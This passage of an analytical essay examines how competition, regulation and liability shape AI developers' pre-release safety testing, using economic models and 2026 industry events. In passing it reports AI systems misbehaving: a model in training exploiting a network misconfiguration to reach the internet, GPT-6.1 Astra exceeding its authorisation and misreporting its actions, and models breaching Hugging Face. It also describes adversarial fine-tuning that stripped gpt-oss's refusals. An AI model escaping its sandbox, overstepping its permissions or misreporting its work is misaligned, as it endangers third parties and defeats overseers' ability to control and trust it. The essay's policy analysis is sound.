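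The clause is only indirect evidence about testing, because it concerns safeguards rather than the time OpenAI spends on tests. It may also change. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced in August that it would revise the framework.

### How people behave in an artificial race

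*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on the effect of rivals, in which pairs of people played an online game. Each player acted as a company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved it forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know which round would be the last.

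The player in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the game. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Even the 90% version strongly rewards taking a little risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also chooses Safe every round will tie and earn 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once will finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of a setback, and so will average about 99 points. But if both players choose Unsafe every round, they tie again and each has a 90% chance of losing everything, so they average only about 7 points.

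The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Before collecting data, they had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then added the 10% version, in which people chose Unsafe somewhat more often. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the paper's test statistics and discussion contradict it.)

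The main findings come from later, exploratory analysis. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Part of this link may reflect some pairs being more reckless throughout, rather than players imitating their rivals. In a statistical model that allows for such differences between pairs, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance for players who had just chosen Safe.

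The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

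Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people take fewer risks without one. Participants also knew the exact risks and had no option to test, so choosing Unsafe was more like skipping a safeguard than skipping a test. The experiment is still some evidence that a rival's risk-taking leads people to take more risks themselves. If managers at AI companies behave similarly, one company's shortcut could lead its rivals to take shortcuts too, even when a shortcut is dangerous for the company that takes it.

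### Developers that slowed down

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that competition doesn't always shorten testing. In August the company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it used the time to strengthen and attack its research environments and to extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covered.

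Another halt came in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training exploited a misconfigured network setting to gain limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology site. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. OpenAI describes the pauses and the shelved release as deliberate "pacing" and says it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

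A developer in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier would have done none of this, expecting its competitors to take the lead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the August pause with Meta's acceleration, so OpenAI does not seem to have waited for everyone else to slow down. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a bad test result can still stop a release.

These events are weaker evidence of how long developers test. The September halt stopped evaluations as well as training, so OpenAI ran fewer tests of its strongest models for those 11 days. In August it paused some of its work on Astra, and it planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model's cyber abilities before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But SecureBio got only four business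 days to examine Astra's abilities in biology, so a company can slow its training considerably without giving outside testers much time.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Its models had recently broken into Hugging Face, and a second breach could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, which included exceeding its authorisation and misreporting its actions, would have annoyed paying customers as well as endangering other people. Competition might have had more influence if the tests had found a hazard that would harm only third parties.

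The US government imposed other delays that year. In June 2026 it barred foreign citizens from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July because it could not tell which users were foreign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. These delays do not show that developers choose to wait. An order President Trump signed that month asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other trusted partners receive them, but the arrangement is voluntary, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

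Developers say they would like to slow down together. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to support international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. These statements fit the view that companies feel pressure from rivals and would welcome relief from it. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, one firm's credible commitment to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. A two-week pause is probably too brief to count as such a commitment, so Meta's acceleration does not refute the model.

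### Rivalry, faster releases or automation

A company might hurry its tests even without competitors, because it would still want to start earning money from a new model. OpenAI's leadership reportedly set the launch date for GPT-4o before testing, which is evidence of commercial pressure but may not be evidence of competition. Competition adds to this pressure if customers who leave during a delay do not come back.

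Frequent releases can also shorten each test without reducing the total time spent testing. A team that tests one model for 24 weeks spends as much time testing as a team that tests eight models for three weeks each. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it could now release better models more often and so needed evaluations that suited a faster schedule.

Shorter tests may be enough if each model differs only a little from one that the developer has already tested. METR's study found that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a developer progressed twice as fast but released four times as many models, each model would be half as large a step, and half the testing time per model would keep pace with progress. OpenAI's testing time fell from about 26 weeks for GPT-4 to one week for GPT-4o. Smaller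 steps could account for that only if GPT-4o was about a twenty-sixth as large a step as GPT-4.

Competition may itself cause frequent releases, in which case the two explanations overlap. But METR's researchers think Anthropic sped up largely because AI now helps with its research, which could lead to faster releases even at a company with no rivals.

Automation can also shorten tests. If software can run in one night the trials that used to take staff a month, the developer can finish sooner without losing precision. But automation cannot explain every shorter test, because a laboratory study of whether novices can follow a model's advice takes about as long as it did in 2023. It also does little to speed up outside testers who must share a limited connection.

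Developers may also be testing earlier, as METR and other evaluators have recommended. A developer that tests throughout training may need less time for testing just before launch, even if it does more testing in total.

These explanations lead to different predictions.

| | Rivalry | Faster releases | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time when a rival is about to launch | Falls | No change | No change |
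| Total testing effort in a year | Falls, or grows more slowly than it otherwise would | Stays level or rises | Staff time falls and computing rises |
| Length of studies that depend on people | Falls | Falls for each release | No change |
| Share of hazards that the tests find | Falls | Holds up only if models change little | Stays level or rises |

To check these explanations, researchers would need a record for each release of when the final model was ready, when each test began and ended, and how many staff hours, trials and computing hours it took. They could then compare a developer's tests when a competitor was about to launch with its tests at quieter times, but this could mislead because competitors choose their launch dates partly in response to one another. Unexpected delays would be more informative. For example, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its competitors had one fewer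 launch to worry about. If rivalry shortens testing, they should have spent longer than usual testing their next models. There would be no reason to expect this if the cause were automation or frequent releases.

While the government was holding back the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI could not reach the wider market sooner by cutting its tests short. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the company hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after the limited one. If OpenAI ran tests in that time that it would otherwise have skipped, its launch schedule had been limiting how much it tested. Otherwise, it probably thought more tests were not worth running.

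A developer could check the claim about automation by running its old, slow tests and its new, fast ones on the same model. Suppose the old tests find 20 serious problems. If the new ones find 18 of them in a tenth of the time, the developer has lost little by shortening the testing period. If they find only eight, it has made its tests much less sensitive to save time.

Embedded evaluators could collect some of these data, but competition may restrict what they can publish. Anthropic removed details from METR's report that would have explained the company's faster progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo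 may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

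## Which developers have most reason to test

A developer that would pay for more of the harm usually has more reason to test, but only up to a point. In the base example, a system had a 10% chance of being hazardous, and releasing it earned the firm $10 billion. A hazardous release caused $200 billion of harm, and the firm paid for a fifth of it. Changing one of these numbers at a time shows which firms would gain most from a test.

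### The share of harm that the firm bears

If the firm bears a share a of the harm, an untested release earns it 10 − 0.1 × 200a = 10 − 20a on average. The firm therefore releases the system if a is below 0.5 and holds it back if a is above 0.5.

When a is below 0.5, a test is useful because it can stop a hazardous release. Each alarm saves the firm 200a − 10, and an alarm occurs with probability 0.1q, so the test is worth (20a − 1)q. When a is above 0.5, a test is useful because a clean result can justify a release that the firm would otherwise refuse. If the firm releases after clean results, it gains an average of 9 from harmless systems and loses an average of (20a − 1)(1 − q) from missed hazards. The test is worth the difference, or nothing if the difference is negative.

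The last two columns of the table show the sensitivity the firm would buy at the original cost of 5q² and at twice that cost.

| Share a | Choice without a test | Worth of a perfect test | Worth of a test with sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity bought at cost 5q² | Sensitivity bought at cost 10q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Release | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | Either | 9 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
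| 0.7 | Hold back | 9 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | Hold back | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Hold back | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A perfect test is worth 9 to every firm that bears at least half the harm, because it detects every hazard. An imperfect test is worth most to a firm that is indifferent between releasing the system and holding it back. A firm that bears all the harm is in the same position as the planner described earlier, so a test with a sensitivity of 0.5 is worth nothing to it.

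The firm that bears the largest share of the harm does not always test the most. At the original cost, it buys a perfect test. At twice that cost, firms test more as their share rises to about 73%, but above that they do not test at all. A firm that bears 70% buys a fairly sensitive test, while one that bears 75% neither tests nor releases the system. A firm may therefore test little because it bears little of the harm or because it bears so much that it will not release the system, and outsiders can easily tell which by whether it releases.

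### The cost of testing and the size of the firm

A developer that already has secure test environments and staff who know how to draw out dangerous abilities can test its next model more cheaply than a newcomer can. In the table, a firm with a share of 0.2 chooses half the sensitivity when the cost doubles.

A developer also has more reason to design a test if it can use it on several models. The firm with a share of 0.2 gains 0.45 per model after paying for the test. If designing the test cost another 0.5, the firm would not design one for a single model, but it would if it could use the same test on two. Frequent releases can therefore encourage a developer to build good tests, even if they leave less time to test each model.

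Large firms have an advantage because a test costs about the same however many customers the model has. A developer with a tenth of the customers would earn 1 from release and do 20 of harm, bearing 4 of that harm itself. An alarm saves this developer only 3, so it chooses a sensitivity of 0.03 and spends $4.5 million, while the larger firm spends $450 million.

Some of this difference makes sense, because a product with fewer users often does less harm. But a single user may be able to cause a disaster with a biological weapon. If the smaller developer's model could still do 200 of harm, and the developer could lose at most 4, its sensitivity would remain at 0.03. Yet a test that stopped its hazardous releases would be worth slightly more to society than the same test at the larger firm, because society would lose less if the smaller product were not released.

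### What the firm already believes

A firm that is nearly sure whether its system is hazardous gains little from a test. With a share of 0.2, the firm releases an untested system if it thinks the chance of a hazard is below 25%. A perfect test is worth 0.3 to the firm at a chance of 1%, 3 at 10%, and 7.5 at 25%. Above 25%, the firm would hold back an untested system, and the test's value falls, reaching 1 at 90%. A test with a sensitivity of 0.5 is worth nothing once the chance reaches 40%, because even a clean result would not justify release.

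Developers of the most capable models have an extra reason to test. Nobody has used similar models before, so these developers are uncertain about the hazards. A developer a year behind can often look at what happened when its rivals released comparable models. If those releases seem to have gone well, it may reasonably put the chance of a hazard at 1% and test very little.

### Leaders and laggards

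The firm with a share of 0.2 would stop testing if the delay cost it more than 0.45, or $450 million, in lost customers. With a share of 0.5, the firm gains 4.05, or $4.05 billion, after paying for the test, so it could accept a much more expensive delay. The cost of a delay depends partly on how close the firm's rivals are.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how the closeness of a race affects safety. In its model, two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. More safety slows a state down, and the state that performs better is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. Each state values a safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe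 win by its rival at 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them.

If the states know each other's capabilities and the slightest lead in performance decides the race, their choices are

leader's safety = min(1, Δ/η)

laggard's safety = (1 − η) × leader's safety,

where Δ is the gap in capability. When η is 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 can choose full safety and still win. If it is ahead by only 0.09, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Learning that they are far apart therefore relaxes the race, while learning that they are close intensifies it.

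States that know only their own capability have to guess their rivals', and the weaker ones take more risk because they expect to be behind. Sharing information about capabilities lowers the overall risk if luck matters a great deal, but raises it if even a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of the danger of guessing. The United States expanded its missile programme rapidly because its air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but by 1961 the Americans had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had four. The paper's historical cases illustrate the mechanism but do not test it.

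The analysis so far assumes that only the winner's safety matters, but the AI developer in second place usually releases its model too. If both developers' safety counts equally and neither knows its own capability, each chooses 45% less safety when η is 0.9 than it would if only the winner's safety counted (unless it would otherwise have chosen the maximum). Each developer takes less care because it gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

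The players in this model are states that invest directly in safety, so it should be applied to companies' tests with some caution. Rivals can also learn how capable an AI system is from a published test of its dangerous abilities. A distant rival could then decide to stop hurrying, or a close rival could see that it still has a chance to win.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also describes an equilibrium in which the firm that is behind always races, while the leader may pause until its rival or safety research catches up. The leader pauses only if it expects the rival to slow down after catching up. In a numerical example where the rival would keep racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races immediately and 0.3396 if it slows down first. Firms in the model choose how fast to go, not how much to test, but a pause would give the leader time to test. The online experiment by Fernández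 Domingos and Han offers only weak evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind.

### When a release cannot be undone

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it after discovering a hazard. It cannot withdraw an *open-weight* model, because it has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the model, keep a copy and train it further.

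Suppose that withdrawing a hazardous model would prevent half of the harm. The firm with a share of 0.2 would then lose 20 instead of 40, so an alarm before release would save it 10 instead of 30. It would choose a sensitivity of 0.1 for a model it could withdraw and 0.3 for one it could not. But if courts blamed whoever had modified an open-weight model, the developer might bear only a tenth of the harm. It would then lose 20 and again choose 0.1. An irreversible release therefore gives a developer more reason to test only if the developer expects to bear much of the harm.

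OpenAI was unusually thorough in testing its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that developers had usually reported how often an open model refused dangerous requests. This is weak evidence of what an attacker could do after retraining the model. The OpenAI researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

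They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend a seven-figure sum on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web and answer specialist questions, some of which asked it to find deliberate mistakes in laboratory instructions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

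The retraining made a large difference in biology. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts' baseline. Testing only the version meant for release would have missed this ability. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. In cybersecurity, the training helped little, and no model broke into the simulated networks without hints.

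OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. The two did about equally well on outside tests run with SecureBio. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model had not reached "High" in either field. If the group had concluded otherwise, OpenAI would have had few options, because attackers can train away the safeguards that "High" requires.

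Even these tests may have underestimated what a determined attacker could do, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also compared gpt-oss with other developers' open models. On most biology tests, at least one of those models already scored about as well. They did not retrain the other models, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

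Tests, like safeguards, matter less when similar help is already available elsewhere. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level. A developer that considers only what its own model adds might not notice.

One case is also not enough to show that OpenAI tested so hard because the release was irreversible. It tests some closed models with reduced refusals too, although training a model specifically to be dangerous goes further.

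### What developers report about their tests

The most recent broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. Seven experts, including Robert Trager, whose race model is discussed above, graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. The table shows each company's grade for risk assessment and the kinds of hazard it reported testing for in the model under review.

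| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Automated AI research | Deception or misalignment | Manipulation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | D+ |
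| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | D− |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No | One public benchmark | No | No | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | No | No | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | No | No | No | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No | F |

A "yes" can cover very different amounts of testing. For cybersecurity, xAI reported results on two public benchmarks. OpenAI reported hacking exercises, 16 attempts at each of 15 simulated networks, a search for flaws in widely used software, and tests by three outside organisations. Z.ai published its benchmark score as a measure of ability rather than as part of a risk assessment.

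Even the leading companies left gaps. The Future of Life Institute says none of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of how much its model helps people cause harm, though its entry for Google DeepMind mentions early results from an outside laboratory trial, possibly of an earlier model. Only OpenAI explained how its outside tests related to internal use, and it said the tests had ended after some broad internal use.

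The companies with the most capable models generally report the most testing. This fits the argument that they are less certain about their models' hazards, but they also tend to have more sales at stake and more experience with tests. Any of these could explain why they report more testing.

Other differences between the firms explain less. Size alone does not account for the grades, since Alibaba is a very large company. Having a written policy is not a reliable guide either. METR found in December 2025 that seven of twelve company policies covered how to draw out a model's full abilities, and Nvidia's did not. Location does not explain the grades, because the three companies with failing overall grades are American, Chinese and European. Companies that release models irreversibly do not reliably report more testing. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both published open-weight models, but neither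 reported any dangerous-capability tests for the model in the table.

Some companies may test little because they would not act on the results. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that ties release decisions to whether a model crosses a threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that stronger companies, namely Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. These companies can still use tests to choose safeguards, but a bad result is now less certain to stop a model. The reviewers noted that Mistral's leaders play down severe risks. If those leaders believe what they say, they would see little point in paying for tests.

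However, published reports reflect how much a company discloses as well as how much it tests. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing looks the same in the table as one that does not test. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it cannot check what companies claim. Five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered, and Mistral and xAI did not reply.

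The law affects what companies publish, too. California requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, whereas China has no binding national rule on assessing such risks. Chinese companies must carry out security assessments before offering their services to the public, but these may cover few dangerous abilities. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the possible dangers of large models, but requires tests only for help with cyberattacks. American and Chinese companies may therefore differ more in what they report than in how much they test.

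Outsiders can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, as OpenAI did with models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Such tests can show how capable a model is even if its developer publishes nothing, but they cannot show how much the developer knew before release.

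## Which rules would raise testing effort

In the original example, the firm buys a test with a sensitivity of 0.3, although society would gain most from a perfect test. A government could order the firm to test more, make every developer wait before using a new model, charge the firm for more of the harm, or bring in outsiders to do some of the testing. The table shows what each rule would do in that example, and the calculations follow.

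| Rule | What it changes for the firm | Sensitivity of testing |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | 0.3 |
| Minimum sensitivity of 0.8 | Its freedom to choose | 0.8 |
| Fixed wait before use | The cost of taking time | 0.3, instead of 0.2 when delay is expensive |
| Payment for all harm, if the firm judges the risk correctly | The value of a test | 1 |
| Payment for all harm, if the firm puts the risk at 2% instead of 10% | The value of a test | 0.38 |
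| Outside test with a sensitivity of 0.3 | The hazards left for the firm to find | 0.45 in total |

### Ordering developers to test

American state laws mostly regulate what developers publish. California's Senate Bill 53 makes large developers describe their methods and summarise their results, but lets them decide how much to test. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

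The European Union goes further. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate large-scale risks, which it calls systemic (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, 2026). A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply. Under the Code, evaluations should be rigorous, target specific risks and match how people will use the model. The Code also covers staff, computing and outside evaluators. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to a passage that the newsletter writer miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR received GPT-5 four weeks, or about 20 business days, before its release in August 2025 and spent three of those weeks testing it. SecureBio had Astra for four days,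 a fifth of the Code's minimum.

The firm in the example would obey a strict rule. If the law demanded a sensitivity of 0.8, the firm would expect to earn 6 + 2.4 − 3.2 = $5.2 billion, less than the $6.45 billion it earns with its own choice but more than the zero it would earn by holding the system back. It would even pay for a perfect test, which would leave it with $4 billion. A weaker minimum of 0.5 would help less. Society's expected loss would fall from $4.75 billion to $1.75 billion, so society would still be better off if the firm released nothing.

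But regulators can't observe sensitivity directly, so they have to judge it from the test's design and resources. EU law also limits how much they may demand, because it requires every measure to be *proportionate*. Mougan and Morlock, who work at the European Commission's AI Office but write in a personal capacity, divide this requirement into three parts.

- An evaluation is *suitable* if it provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in the model's performance, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous.
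- It is *necessary* if no other evaluation would be at least as informative and less of a burden. The burden includes staff, computing and time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model.
- It is *balanced* if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. This depends on the size of the company, and on whether the company created its own constraints. A developer that chose an early launch date would presumably have a weak case for a shorter test.

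Mougan and colleagues apply this to the risk that a criminal uses a model to find unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three tests they compare, shows the model which lines of code may contain a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help would probably fail in a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could carry one out. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws, and appears to cost the most. A regulator could require only the cheapest test at first, and require the others if the model did well on it or showed other signs of danger.

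This can save a lot of money. Suppose 10 of 100 models are hazardous, a simple test costs $20,000, and a realistic one costs $1 million. Giving every model the realistic test would cost $100 million. If the simple test clears 70% of harmless models and wrongly clears 2% of hazardous ones, about 37 models go on to the realistic test, and the total cost is about $39 million. But the approach depends on good elicitation in the simple test. If testers elicit so little that it wrongly clears 20% of hazardous models, two of the ten will never get the realistic test.

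The most serious objection to prescribed testing is that developers will concentrate on whatever the regulator checks. A company might split 100 weeks of staff time equally between a hazard on the regulator's list and one that isn't. If the law requires 80 weeks on the listed hazard and the company hires no more staff, only 20 weeks remain for the other, down from 50.

Regulators could keep some test questions secret so that developers cannot prepare for them, but this does not always help. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six AI companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, while customers, investors and a regulator react to their scores. Secret questions brought the scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden scoring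 rewarded. The simulation is a way to find ideas worth testing, and it concerns product quality more than danger, but it suggests that secrecy cannot make up for a poor choice of what to measure. The better reply to the objection is to define the duty by the harm regulators want to prevent and let the required tests change, as the Code's emphasis on risk scenarios allows.

### Making every developer wait

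A developer may cut its tests short because rivals can get ahead while it waits for the results. A government could weaken this motive by requiring a minimum wait between the end of a model's training and its first use, including use by the developer's own employees.

Suppose that each 0.1 of sensitivity takes the firm a week of testing, and that each week of delay costs it $100 million in lost customers. A test of sensitivity q then costs the firm $q billion in lost customers, in addition to the $5q² billion it spends on the test. The firm maximises 3q − q − 5q² and chooses a sensitivity of 0.2. If the law makes all developers wait three weeks anyway, testing during that time adds no delay, so the firm returns to 0.3.

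A longer wait would not improve the test, because the firm stops at 0.3 even when testing doesn't delay its launch. The rule removes the reason to hurry, but a developer can still run a weak test in the first week and spend the rest of the wait preparing to launch. A wait would therefore work best alongside minimum standards for the tests.

Developers might welcome a law that made them all wait, because none would then have to risk waiting alone. In some of the races that Choi and colleagues modelled, both developers would have earned more by waiting, but neither could safely wait unless the other did too.

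The effect of the wait depends largely on when it begins. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had voluntarily withheld from the public for four months at the time of writing. If employees can use a model during the wait, they can use it to build its successor, so the race continues while the public sees less of what the company has. Their use could also cause the internal accidents that METR wants developers to test for in advance.

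Existing rules seem to cover internal use only in part. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the Californian and European rules. The procedures cover released models and, "in some cases", models that OpenAI uses internally, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight.

A fixed wait also delays harmless models as much as dangerous ones, and developers in other countries might not follow it. The government could exempt small updates, but then developers would have a reason to describe new models as updates. It would also have to restart the wait whenever training resumed, or a developer could test one version and release another.

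### When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

If the firm judged the danger correctly and had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would make the same choices as society. Guerreiro and colleagues ask what happens when developers are more optimistic than everyone else. Their model has two periods. In the first, the developer can release its product to everyone or test it on part of the public. What it learns helps determine whether everyone gets the product in the second.

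For example, suppose each user gains 10 from an AI product in each period, and the developer can charge the full 10. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the product is dangerous, in which case each user's activity does 100 of harm to other people. The expected harm is 20 per user, so releasing the product to everyone would cause an expected net loss of 10 per user.

A trial could still be worthwhile. Suppose that a trial with a fraction m of the public has a √m chance of revealing whether the product is dangerous. If it reveals that the product is safe, which the regulator considers 80% likely, everyone can use it in the second period and gain 10. The expected gain per member of the public is

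8√m − 10m,

where the second term is the expected loss during the trial. This is highest when m is 0.16. A trial with 16% of the public has a 40% chance of giving an answer, and society gains 3.2 from the information and loses 1.6 from the trial.

An unregulated developer that ignores the harm would skip the trial and sell to everyone. In the full model, the developer suffers a little of the harm itself, as any member of the public does, so it sometimes runs a trial. But it includes too many people, because it counts only its own small share of the harm. Because such a trial exposes the public to the product, more testing is not always better.

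#### Why taxes fail

A tax equal to the harm done, like full liability, works if the developer shares the regulator's estimate of the danger. An optimistic developer expects to pay less tax than the regulator expects. If it puts the chance of danger at 15%, it expects to lose only 5 per user in a trial, so it maximises 8.5√m − 5m and includes 72% of the public. If it puts the chance at 5%, it expects to pay 5 in tax and earn 10 per user, so it sells to everyone immediately.

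The regulator could instead charge for the harm it expects, which is 20 per user during the first period. This brings the trials much closer to the right size, but still leaves them too large.

| Developer's estimate of the chance of danger | Share of the public in the trial, if taxed on actual harm | Share in the trial, if taxed on the harm the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 16% |
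| 15% | 72% | 18% |
| 5% | 100% | 23% |

The remaining error comes from optimism. A developer that is 95% sure its product is safe thinks the trial is very likely to lead to a profitable release, so it overvalues the trial even when it pays the right amount for the harm. An extra charge of about 1.9 per trial user would correct this. The developer with an estimate of 15% would need an extra charge of only about 0.6.

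The regulator cannot tell which developer is more optimistic. If it asks, both have a reason to claim to be pessimistic, because pessimists pay the lower charge. If it charges both an extra 1.25, the more optimistic developer includes about 18% of the public in its trial, which is too many, and the other includes about 14%, which is too few. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore conclude that ordinary taxes, which charge a fixed rate per user, cannot achieve the best outcome when developers' beliefs are private.

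#### How the two-stage rule works

Their solution is to regulate the trial directly, in two stages. In the first, the regulator either approves the product for everyone or requires a trial with at most a set share of the public, here 16%. Developers who are more optimistic than the regulator would all like a larger trial, so they all use the full allowance. The regulator therefore gets the trial it wants without knowing what any developer believes. In the second stage, everyone sees the results, and the regulator either approves the product or orders the developer to withdraw it.

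A limit on the number of users also works when developers cannot pay for the harm, because it does not depend on what they can afford. Suppose that the tax on actual harm can't exceed the developer's revenue of 10 per user. Even a developer that agrees with the regulator then has an 80% chance of keeping that revenue if it sells to everyone. It expects to earn 8 per user, so it has no reason to run a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues add that a sufficiently abrupt tax could match the limit, for example by taking all of a developer's revenue unless it chose the right number of users, but such a tax would in effect order the developer to choose that number.

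The rule is limited as a way to raise testing effort because, in the model, the number of users alone determines how much everyone learns. A real developer could run a trial of the required size and barely look at the results. Guerreiro and colleagues also count expert red-teaming as a form of trial, but experts attacking a system in a secure environment expose few outsiders to harm. For those tests, a regulator would usually need to set a minimum rather than a maximum.

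The rule also relies on the regulator's estimate of the danger. If the true chance in the example were 5%, immediate release would be best, and the trial would keep a useful product from most of the public. The usual reply is that the trial's results can correct the regulator's estimate as well as the developer's. Guerreiro and colleagues point to local trials of self-driving cars and to finance, where more than 50 regulators have adopted schemes that let firms test new products on limited groups of customers. They concede that doing the same for AI worldwide would take large public investment in computing and expertise.

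### Lawsuits and insurance

A California lawsuit may soon show how liability affects testing. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face. He calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits from its allegedly risky practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

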